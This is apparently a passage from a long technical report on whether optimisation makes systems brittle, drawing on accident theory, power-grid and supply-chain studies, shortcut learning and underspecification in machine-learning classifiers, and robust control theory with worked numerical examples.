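In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained disasters without relying on optimisation. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can see at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot intervene.

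Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators thought there was too much water in the reactor's cooling system and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but together they misled the operators. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make such accidents more likely because they add parts that may interact. In the factory example, by contrast, spending more on protection against a hazard always reduces the damage.

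Perrow offered no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to decide after a system has failed that it had too much of both. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but had few serious accidents given how dangerous the work was. They attributed much of this to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting the person with the most relevant knowledge decide. Perrow's supporters can reply that a major accident may just not have happened yet, but no safety record could count against that reply.

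In *Antifragile* (2012), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer and former options trader, calls something fragile if harm grows faster than the size of the shock. *On the complexity of engineered systems and its effect on protocol deployment* explains a similar idea with a coffee cup. Someone can drop the cup one centimetre 300 times without damaging it, but a single drop of 3 metres, the same total distance, destroys it.

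Taleb calls something *antifragile* if it gains from variability. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays the square of a price change. If the price always moves by 5, the contract pays 25. If it moves by 0 or 10 with equal probability, the average move is still 5 but the average payment is 50.

Taleb holds that people can detect fragility from the shape of this response without estimating how likely each shock is. The manager can tell that the factory's flood protection is fragile in Taleb's sense without knowing the chance of a flood. If half of the protection is out of action on the day of a flood, the loss doubles from 13.5 to 27, whereas 50% more protection would reduce the loss only to 9. If these two cases are equally likely, the average loss is 18, so variation in the protection increases the expected loss from a flood even when the average amount of protection stays the same.

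However, a system's response rarely keeps the same shape for shocks of every size. Exercise strengthens a muscle, but too heavy a load tears it. Calling something antifragile therefore makes sense only up to some limit, and anyone who relies on it must estimate how likely a shock beyond that limit is, which is the kind of estimate of rare events that Taleb hoped to avoid.

### What does robustness cost in practice?

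Some studies of lean supply chains, which hold little stock, find that removing buffers makes disruptions worse, while others find that lean firms notice problems sooner and recover faster. Power grids allow a more precise comparison because planners can simulate the same grid with and without protection.

In *A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion*, Forghani, Reichenberg and colleagues (2026) planned a power system for 25 regions covering Germany and its neighbours. Their program calculated how much generation, hydrogen storage and transmission to build, and where. Planning models for large areas usually assume that every line between regions always works. Checking every combination of failures soon becomes impractical, because even a network of 20 lines can lose one line in 20 ways, two in 190 and three in 1,140.

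Forghani and colleagues instead generated random histories of outages. In their model, each line fails at a constant rate, which is higher for longer lines, and stays out of service until it is repaired. The program searched for a plan that kept costs down in the most severe of the sampled histories, and the researchers then simulated that plan in 1,000 outage scenarios.

These robust plans almost eliminated *loss of load* (demand that the grid fails to meet), and their average cost was within 0.2% of the cost of the plan that assumed no line ever fails. A common rule of thumb, which requires each region to have enough dependable capacity to exceed its own peak demand, also nearly eliminated loss of load, but the robust plans cost about 4.5% less. They changed the type and location of capacity more than the amount, for example by spreading storage across the network.

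This suggests that protection need not be expensive. Many grid layouts may cost nearly the same, so a planner could choose a safer one for little extra money. The 0.2% figure needs careful interpretation, because the model heavily penalises unmet demand, which may have raised the average cost of the unprotected plan.

The protection also covers a narrow set of events. Only lines can fail in the model, and they fail independently of each other and of the weather. For each scenario, the simulated operator knows in advance when every outage will start and end. These assumptions exclude a storm that brings down several neighbouring lines at once, during a week when demand is high and wind turbines have shut down. In this report's terms, the study measures the cost of robustness to a stated set of disturbances and provides little evidence about resilience.

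There is similar evidence from real operations. *The Role of Route-Level Decisions* (Ahuja, Alan and Arikan, 2025) used passenger data from Southwest Airlines and the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a law that had restricted flights from Dallas Love Field. A passenger whose first flight is late may miss a connection that leaves on time, so records of flight delays alone may not show the problem. According to the University of Kansas's *Airlines can improve travel efficiency and resilience by incorporating passenger-level data*, the researchers found that moving a small share of passengers with tight connections to other itineraries could bring large improvements with little loss of efficiency.

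*Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for why companies don't already buy such cheap protection. A supplier that makes a highly specialised part raises its customers' output in good times. But when a link in the chain breaks, customers have more trouble finding a replacement, and production takes longer to recover. The supplier ignores most of that cost because other firms bear it. In the model, supply chains therefore become more productive in good times, and slower to recover in bad times, than is best for society. Customers can offset part of the problem by holding stock or buying from several suppliers.

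The resulting fragility may also appear suddenly. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026) describes a model in which a network of firms gradually becomes more efficient and can reach a critical line, near which small changes in stocks have very large effects on stability. This is closer to brittleness in the technical sense than the factory example, in which losses rise steadily as the probabilities change. The model has not yet been calibrated against data on real firms, so nobody knows how close actual supply chains are to such a line.

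Someone also has to pay for capacity that is idle most of the time. *Resilience metrics to guide back-up investments in the power system* (2025) models the European power system and finds that back-up plants very rarely run at full capacity, and gas plants hardly ever do, which threatens their financial viability. A company that looks only at ordinary years has good reason to close such a plant, even if the grid will need it in a severe winter.

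## Does training a model to fit its data make it brittle?

Training a model is a form of optimisation. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a network to suit its examples, much as Carlson and Doyle's forester arranges trees to suit the expected sparks. Usually the algorithm minimises the average error over those examples, so it favours any pattern that lowers the average, whether or not the pattern holds outside them.

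Suppose the training examples are 500 photographs of cows, 475 of them on grass, and 500 of camels, 475 of them on sand. A rule that uses only the ground gets 95% right. A rule that uses the animal's outline gets 90% right, because some animals are half hidden. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the most accurate way to combine them on these photographs is to follow the ground rule whenever they disagree. On a beach, the combined rule labels every cow a camel, while the outline rule would still identify nine in ten cows correctly.

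The usual test would not reveal the problem, because engineers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing, and about 95% of the animals in that part would also stand on the expected ground. Researchers call such a test *in-distribution*. An *out-of-distribution* test uses data from different conditions, such as the beach.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". It defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution ones.

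In their simplest demonstration, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The training images always had stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training images equally well, and so would one based on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The training data therefore gave the network no way to determine which rule the researchers intended.

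They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and made a reasonable guess at the diagnosis from how common pneumonia was there.

Geirhos and colleagues warned that adding data rarely removes shortcuts. In the cow example, a million more photographs with the same mix would leave the ground rule five points ahead, while enough photographs from beaches and barns would remove its advantage. The network's design matters too. A convolutional network could not have used location to separate stars from moons, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

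Researchers still find shortcuts in newer models. *PragMatch* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, cites an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which such models answered questions about diagrams better than chance without seeing the diagrams. Some answers must therefore be guessable from the questions alone, but this does not prove that the models ignore a diagram when they have one.

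### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Training selects the ground rule because it fits the photographs better than the outline rule. With the stars and moons, several rules fit equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with equally good in-distribution scores. If those models behave differently in other conditions, an arbitrary detail such as the random starting values determines which behaviour the engineer gets.

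One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, each infected person infects *β* others a day and stays infectious for *D* days on average, so infections grow at a daily rate of

*β* − 1/*D*.

Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, *β* − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.1 both when *β* is 0.6 and *D* is 2 and when *β* is 0.2 and *D* is 10. Both pairs of values fit the first weeks equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 1.5% with the first pair and 15% with the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help to tell them apart, but more precise early counts would hardly help.

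For their main test on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, and finished training 30 copies of it on ImageNet with different random settings. They then tested all the copies on damaged photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

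| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied about 20 times as much. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones. The BiT copies also varied more on damaged photographs, so a larger network and more data did not remove the underspecification.

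However, the differences between copies are small compared with the 56-point drop that the ResNet copies shared on pixelated images. Underspecification explains why identically trained copies differ, but not why all 50 did badly.

The same problem affected a medical system. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.

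### A classifier built on 900 weak clues

When a problem is underspecified, one of the equally accurate models may also be robust. But *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust.

The task is to predict a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 900, each normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time.

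The average of the weak features predicts the label much better than any one of them does. It still has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√900, or about 0.033, because independent errors mostly cancel. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time.

If an adversary shifts every weak feature by 0.2 against the label, the mean moves from 0.1 on the right side of zero to 0.1 on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. Each shift is small, but they all point the same way, so averaging does not cancel them. If each feature moved by 0.2 in a random direction instead, accuracy would stay at about 99.8%.

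Only an adversary who knows the label can arrange the first kind of shift, but accidents can move many features together. If a new camera lowered all 900 features by 0.2 regardless of the label, the classifier would get nearly every −1 example right and nearly every +1 example wrong, for an accuracy of about 50%.

A training algorithm that minimises average error must rely on the weak features, because their average is wrong only 0.1% of the time, while the strong feature alone is wrong 5% of the time. The best possible classifier uses all 901 features, but it typically gives the weak ones together about six times as much influence as the strong one. It is right about 99.95% of the time before the adversary's shift and 0.6% after it. More data from the same source would lead to the same weights, because the weak features do predict the label.

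Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier in this task. If *p* is the accuracy of the strong feature and *δ* is a classifier's ordinary error rate, its accuracy against the adversary is at most

*pδ* / (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.95, this equals 19*δ*. A classifier that is 99% accurate in ordinary conditions can therefore be at most 19% accurate against the adversary, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate against it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the adversary.

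### When the trade-off disappears

In this task, the trade-off disappears if the strong feature is always right, because a classifier can then ignore the weak ones without losing accuracy. It also disappears if the shifts are small enough. With a shift of 0.04, the average of the weak features is still 96.4% accurate, which is more accurate than the strong feature.

A model may be able to classify real images both accurately and robustly. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examined four image datasets and found that the distance between images from different classes was much larger than the changes researchers usually let an adversary make. It also proves that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for data separated in this way.

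*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists, but learning it takes more data than learning to classify ordinary examples perfectly.

The standard way to look for a network that withstands small changes to its inputs is *adversarial training*. At each step, the algorithm finds the small change to each training example that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to reduce the error on the changed examples. Tsipras and colleagues found that this could improve ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it when they were plentiful. Newer comparisons still show this loss of accuracy. Among the 56 image classifiers in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), most of those less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 (76.19%) were adversarially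 trained.

So the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not mathematically inevitable for real images, but in practice adversarial training often still makes models somewhat less accurate as it makes them more robust.

### Accuracy in and out of distribution

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and usually found that those more accurate on data like their training data were also more accurate on data from a different source. This is evidence against the idea that training for accuracy generally makes models brittle. For 219 ImageNet models, after the accuracy scale was stretched near 0% and 100%, a straight line relating accuracy on the two test sets accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set whose makers had closely repeated the original procedure. Among 162 models that classified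 satellite images, the figure for images from later years was 98.4%.

A model on such a line can still lose a lot of accuracy when conditions change. The line means only that models with higher scores in the original conditions also tend to score higher in the new ones. Training on between 1% and 80% of one dataset moved the models along the line without changing it, so more data of the same kind improved both scores.

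This result is compatible with the experiment on 50 ResNets, where ordinary scores had little predictive value, because the two studies compared different ranges of models. Miller and colleagues included both poor and excellent models, while the 50 ResNets were almost equal on ordinary photographs. There can be a strong trend across a wide range of models even if models with the same score differ unpredictably.

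The trend also does not hold for some shifts. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect breast cancer in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Artificially varying the training images narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

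Later work on other models also finds that those with better scores in familiar conditions tend to do better in new ones. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes this trend in language models and removes its effect statistically before comparing tests. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger image classifiers lost less accuracy when conditions changed. In the family of networks it analysed, this advantage came from their higher accuracy in ordinary conditions, and after adjusting for that accuracy, larger networks did somewhat worse.

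### Does exposure to more varied images help?

BiT did far better than ResNet-50 on every test with damaged images in the table above, but it had both a bigger network and more training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The web is also full of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so a model trained on web images may score well on damaged photographs only because it has seen similar damage before.

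To test this, Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs from 16 everyday categories, producing more than 130,000 images. These images were at a distance of about 70 from a large web collection on a standard measure, compared with about 40 for the older damaged photographs.

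Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on the older damaged photographs but was much lower on the new ones. The drop was partly deliberate, because the researchers made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a standard network could only guess.

The comparison with people is therefore more informative. Nineteen students viewed each image for 2.5 seconds and chose one of the 16 categories, making 11,400 judgements. The best models matched or beat the best students, whereas people had outperformed models in similar earlier experiments. The experiment tested only simple categories and artificial distortions, but it is good evidence that training to fit data can produce models that classify unfamiliar images well.

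### When the better model does worse

An average over new data can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The training images came from four collections, and the out-of-distribution test used 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and new images was 0.86.

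They then used an optimisation program to search the new images for a subset on which this correlation was as low as possible. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that were better at the familiar hospitals tended to be worse on these images.

A small example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose model A correctly classifies 54 of the 75 images in the subset and 24 of the 25 outside it, while model B correctly classifies 57 in the subset and 15 outside it. Model A wins overall by 78 to 72, although it does worse on the subset, which contains three-quarters of the images.

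The program searched for a negative correlation, so it might have found one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation with another. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear when the two groups had different kinds of architecture. Randomly chosen images kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to chance or to hard images alone.

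The extent of the reversal varied greatly between datasets. When the new data were sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal had only 250 of 3,929 images. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. A correlation of −0.3 still leaves many exceptions, so the percentages do not show that the best model was the worst one on those images.

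Models that combine vision and language did not show the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues tested some without further training, and those that were more accurate on the familiar X-rays were generally more accurate on the selected ones too, with a correlation of 0.94. The researchers caution that both sets may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data. The program had also chosen the images using other models, so a new search might find different images on which vision-language models fail.

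*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a related paper led by Salaudeen, argues that accuracy so often carries over partly because many popular tests contain no change that would make a shortcut harmful. In the cow example, a model that relied on grass would look robust if its out-of-distribution test showed cows in another country's grassy fields.

### Optimisation, objective or data?

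Changing the training objective can produce a robust model instead of a brittle one from the same data. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a version of the task with slightly stronger weak features. Minimising the ordinary average loss gives a classifier with less than 1% accuracy against the adversary, while minimising the loss after the worst allowed shift gives one that relies on the strong feature and has accuracy *p* with or without the adversary. In the original example, using the strong feature alone would even give higher average accuracy if the adversary shifted more than about 5% of the cases being averaged.

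Changing the data can have the same effect. In the storm experiment with FourCastNet, networks trained in the same way succeeded or failed depending on whether their data included strong cyclones. Similarly, the ground under the cows stops being a useful cue for recognizing them once the training photographs come from enough places.

The training algorithm still has some influence. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual method, gradient descent, favours simple functions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks so easy that a model should not have needed misleading features. Models trained with gradient descent used them anyway, which the paper traces to two kinds of imbalance that such features create in the data. When several models fit equally well, the algorithm and its random seed also determine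 which one the engineer gets.

Models therefore become brittle mainly because their objective counts only average error on the recorded cases and an unreliable pattern in the data lowers that error, not because of optimisation itself. Training harder on the same objective and data will not stop a model from using the pattern if the best solution depends on it.

Engineers can get some idea of how to make a model less brittle by training several copies and testing them in changed conditions. If the copies behave differently, choosing the best may improve robustness with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. If they all fail, the engineers need to change the data, the objective or the design of the network. On the pixelated photographs, choosing the best of the 50 ResNets would probably have gained about five percentage points over the average copy, while switching to BiT, which has a larger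 network and broader training, gained 36.

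## How can a controller be made robust to errors in its model?

Each action a controller takes changes the situation it measures next, so its mistakes can carry over in a way that a classifier's mistakes on separate photographs do not. Suppose a ship drifts one degree off course and the autopilot turns the rudder too far. If the ship ends up 0.9 degrees off on the other side, then 0.81 degrees off on the first side, and so on, the error shrinks toward zero and engineers call the control loop *stable*. If the error instead goes to 1.1 degrees, then 1.21, the loop is *unstable*, and the error keeps growing until something breaks or reaches its limit.

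An inaccurate model of the ship can turn the first case into the second. A *stability margin* is how much error a loop can tolerate before this happens. The *gain margin* is how much stronger or weaker the ship's response can be than the model predicts. The *phase margin* is how much extra delay the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle, where 360° is one full cycle of an oscillation.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

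The standard optimal controller for a linear system minimises the average of a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. If it can measure every relevant variable, it is guaranteed a generous phase margin of at least 60°, and the loop stays stable even if the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out the commands) delivers little more than half the expected force.

Most controllers measure only some of the variables, so engineers add a filter that estimates the rest from noisy measurements. The combination is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margin for errors in the model.

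He proved this with an example that has two variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, of which the controller can measure only the first:

rate of change of *x*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

rate of change of *x*₂ = *x*₂ + *u* + *w*

measurement = *x*₁ + *v*

Here *u* is the control action, and *w* and *v* are noise. Without control, any deviation grows exponentially. The optimal action is −*f* times the sum of the two estimates. The filter corrects each estimate by *d* times the gap between the measurement and the value it expected. The recipe sets both gains:

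*f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*),

where *q* is the weight on deviations and *σ* is the strength of the noise *w*. If both are 60, both gains are 10.

Now suppose the actuator delivers *m* times the expected force, while the filter still assumes that *m* is 1. Doyle showed that the loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − *m*)*df* > 0 and *d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df* > 0.

With both gains at 10, the first condition requires *m* to be below 1.01 and the second requires it to be above 0.92. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a full stability calculation raises the lower limit to about 0.93. The loop therefore becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% stronger or about 7% weaker than the model assumes.

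The weakness comes from the filter, which estimates *x*₂ partly from the expected effect of the control action, so its estimate is wrong when the actuator is stronger than expected. If the controller could measure both variables exactly, the same control gain of 10 would keep the loop stable for any *m* above 0.2.

Raising *q* or *σ* makes the margins smaller, although Doyle noted that engineers had often treated such changes as ways to make a design less sensitive. Lowering them helps only a little, because neither gain can fall below 4, and the loop therefore always becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1/16, or about 6%, stronger than the model assumes. Many other LQG designs have good margins, but the method does not guarantee them, and Doyle concluded that engineers must test the margins of each design.

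### What feedback cannot remove

Some limits on control remain even with a perfect model. Disturbances come at different frequencies, from the slow push of a steady wind to rapid vibration. The *sensitivity* of a feedback loop at a given frequency, written |*S*(*ω*)|, is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by the size of its effect without feedback. A value of 0.5 means feedback halves the effect, and a value of 2 means feedback doubles it.

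The engineer Hendrik Bode found that a designer cannot make the sensitivity small everywhere. If the system and its controller are both stable and respond less and less at high frequencies, then

∫ ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two must balance. For an unstable system, the right-hand side is π times the sum of the rates at which its unstable motions grow, so amplification must outweigh suppression.

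Suppose a controller halves all disturbances up to 10 radians per second (about 1.6 cycles per second). This contributes 10 × ln 0.5, or −6.9, to the integral. If the loop amplifies only frequencies between 10 and 20 radians per second, it must double disturbances throughout that range. If it can spread the amplification from 10 to 40 radians per second, a factor of 1.26 is enough. A controller that cuts the slow disturbances to a tenth of their size would have to amplify those between 10 and 40 radians per second by a factor of about 2.2.

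Real hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein (2003) calls the *available bandwidth* in *Respect the Unstable*. A designer has to do the balancing below that frequency, and so can't spread the amplification unnoticeably thinly over an infinite range, as theory would allow. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

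Balancing a stick on one hand is an example of this limit. A falling stick of length *L* tips over at a rate of √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so short sticks fall faster. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at roughly 10 to 15 radians per second. If it is 12.5 and the amplification is spread evenly across it, the person must amplify disturbances by a factor of at least 2.2 with a one-metre stick, 4.8 with a 25-centimetre stick and 12 with a 10-centimetre stick. A control loop that amplifies disturbances so strongly is also close to instability, and small errors in the person's movements are enough to make the stick fall.

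The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same problem. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which wastes lift, so the designers reduced drag and weight by making the X-29 slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. This made it far more unstable at lower speeds, where an uncorrected deviation could grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling in about 0.12 seconds. Airframe bending and computer speed limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second.

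Stein used Bode's integral to calculate that any controller with the required performance would amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75. Within these limits, his own design achieved a phase margin of at most 35°, below the military standard of 45°. Several teams had tried and failed to find an acceptable controller with modern optimisation software. According to Stein, they didn't recognise the limit until late in the project because the software obscured it. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the standard, and measurements in flight closely matched his calculation.

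All these margins assume that the control surfaces can move as fast as the controller commands. Stein simulated an X-29 controller with a realistic speed limit on the surfaces. The response to small commands was stable but overshot by about 100%. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their speed limit, and once they had reached it, a very slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. This is brittleness in the technical sense, and it can't be predicted from a margin calculated for small movements.

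### Designing for the worst model in a set

In robust control, the engineer accounts for model error by specifying a set of possible systems instead of a single one. The engineer then looks for a controller that keeps every system in the set stable and performs as well as possible in the worst case.

A system with one variable is enough to show how this works and what it costs. Suppose that at each step

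next *x* = *ax* + *u* + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 1, and the controller sets *u* = −*kx*. If *e* = *a* − *k*, the next value of *x* is *ex* plus noise. Once the loop has settled, the variance *V* of *x* must satisfy *V* = *e*²*V* + 1, which gives

*V* = 1/(1 − *e*²).

The best choice is *k* = *a*, which leaves only the noise. If *e* reaches 1 in either direction, the variance grows without bound.

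An engineer thinks that *a* is probably 1.2 but could be anywhere from 1 to 2. Setting *k* to 1.2 gives a variance of 1 if *a* is 1.2 and 2.78 if *a* is 2. The robust choice is to set *k* to 1.5, the middle of the range, which keeps the variance from exceeding 1.33. This raises the variance from 1 to 1.10 if *a* is 1.2, but cuts the worst case by about half.

The protection extends only slightly beyond the stated range. If *a* were 2.6, the robust controller would be unstable too. If *a* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5, no fixed value of *k* would keep the system stable across the whole range, because the range is wider than 2. The engineer would have to measure *a* more accurately or let the controller adjust *k* while it runs.

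For machines with many variables, engineers often describe the set of possible models by frequency. They may know an aircraft's response to slow movements to within a few per cent but know little about its response to fast vibration. The best-known method is *H*∞ optimisation, which *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* (Kwakernaak, 1993) traces to a 1979 conference paper by George Zames. The engineer weights each frequency by its importance, and the method then makes the highest point of a curve, such as the sensitivity, as low as possible. Bode's integral still applies, so a lower peak means less suppression at other frequencies. A controller that also has to tolerate large errors at high frequencies must respond gently to fast disturbances, which usually makes it slower.

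### Can a robust controller be fragile itself?

A controller's own coefficients can also be slightly wrong, for example because a computer rounds them or an electronic component doesn't quite match its label. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, examined controllers that other researchers had designed by *H*∞ and related methods. They reported that "vanishingly small perturbations" of some controllers' coefficients made the loop unstable. They argued that these controllers were extremely fragile to errors in their own coefficients, even though they were robust to errors in the model of the machine.

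The control theorist P. M. Mäkilä replied that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that engineers could fix the problem by changing either the optimisation criterion or the way they built the controller. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four points in a response, which the journal printed with his comment as *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998).

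In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio (2007) recalculated the examples and found that much of the fragility came from how Keel and Bhattacharyya had measured it. In the most extreme example, a controller for an electromagnetic suspension, the original measure allowed the coefficients to change by only about 0.00000000000015%.

That measure treats the controller's 14 coefficients as a single vector. It is the length of the shortest change that makes the loop unstable, divided by the length of the whole vector. One of the coefficients is about 8 × 10¹⁷, so the vector is very long. The shortest destabilising change is almost entirely a change of 1,179 in a coefficient of 1,468, which is tiny compared with the vector but 80% of that coefficient. Moreira and Basilio instead calculated that the loop stays stable as long as every coefficient changes by less than 6.58%.

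Another of the examples really was fragile. Its designers wanted the loop to remain stable even if its gain rose to 3.5 times the intended value. Mäkilä found that Keel and Bhattacharyya had used a wrongly calculated controller, but even the corrected one could tolerate changes of only 0.14% in its coefficients. The loop also became unstable if the gain fell by 0.35%, because the designers had optimised it to withstand only increases.

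Moreira and Basilio changed the criterion to cover errors in both directions and in delay. The resulting controller was simpler, tolerated changes of 14.2% in its coefficients, and stayed stable at any gain from 75% to 150% of the intended value. So the fragility in this example came from the objective, as in several of the forest and classifier examples. But one of the other controllers tolerated less than 1% even by the fairer measure, so Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning still applies that an engineer should check a finished controller for errors in its own coefficients as well as in the model.

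### When is it safe to trust an estimate?

The size of the error in a model learned from data depends partly on how much data the engineer collected. The simplest way to design a controller from the data is to fit a model, treat it as exact and calculate the best controller for it. Control theorists call this *certainty equivalence*.

In the one-variable system, the controller estimates *a* as *â* and sets *u* = −*âx*, so *e* is the estimation error. Small errors barely raise the variance, but it climbs steeply as the error approaches 1. An error of 0.1 raises it by only 1%, an error of 0.5 by 33%, and an error of 0.9 more than fivefold. At an error of 1, the variance grows without limit.

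Suppose the engineer estimates *a* by setting *x* to 1, applying no control, recording the next value and averaging over *N* such trials. The typical error is 1/√*N*. With 100 trials it is 0.1, and the controller keeps the variance within about 1% of the best possible. With 400 trials the typical error is 0.05, and the excess variance falls to about 0.25%. With only 4 trials the typical error is 0.5, and there is about a 5% chance that the error exceeds 1 and the loop is unstable.

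*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proved that the same pattern holds for linear systems with many variables. Once the model is accurate enough, the extra cost of certainty equivalence is at most proportional to the square of the model error. Because the error usually shrinks as 1/√*N*, the extra cost shrinks as 1/*N*. The best bound for an earlier robust method was proportional to the error itself, and so to 1/√*N*, but it holds for much larger errors.

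These results are upper limits on the performance lost to model error, and some are very loose. One multiplies the squared error by 200 and by the ninth power of a number always greater than 1. If that number is 3, its ninth power is nearly 20,000. So the theory shows how quickly more data reduces the loss, but it gives little idea of how many experiments a particular machine needs.

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) introduces the robust method. (*Sample complexity* is the amount of data needed to reach a given level of performance.) The engineer first fits a model to a few experiments, then estimates how wrong the model could be, for example by repeatedly simulating new data from it, refitting, and seeing how much the results vary. Finally, a program looks for a controller that would keep stable every system within the estimated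 error of the model, at the lowest guaranteed cost.

Dean and colleagues compared certainty equivalence with the robust method on a simulated system with three linked variables, each of which would grow by about 1% per step without control. They repeated the procedure 100 times, and even with 60 experiments of six steps each, certainty equivalence gave a stable loop in only about 80 repetitions. The engineer could not tell from the calculation which repetitions had failed. When the robust method cannot find a safe controller, its program reports that no solution exists, so the engineer knows to collect more data.

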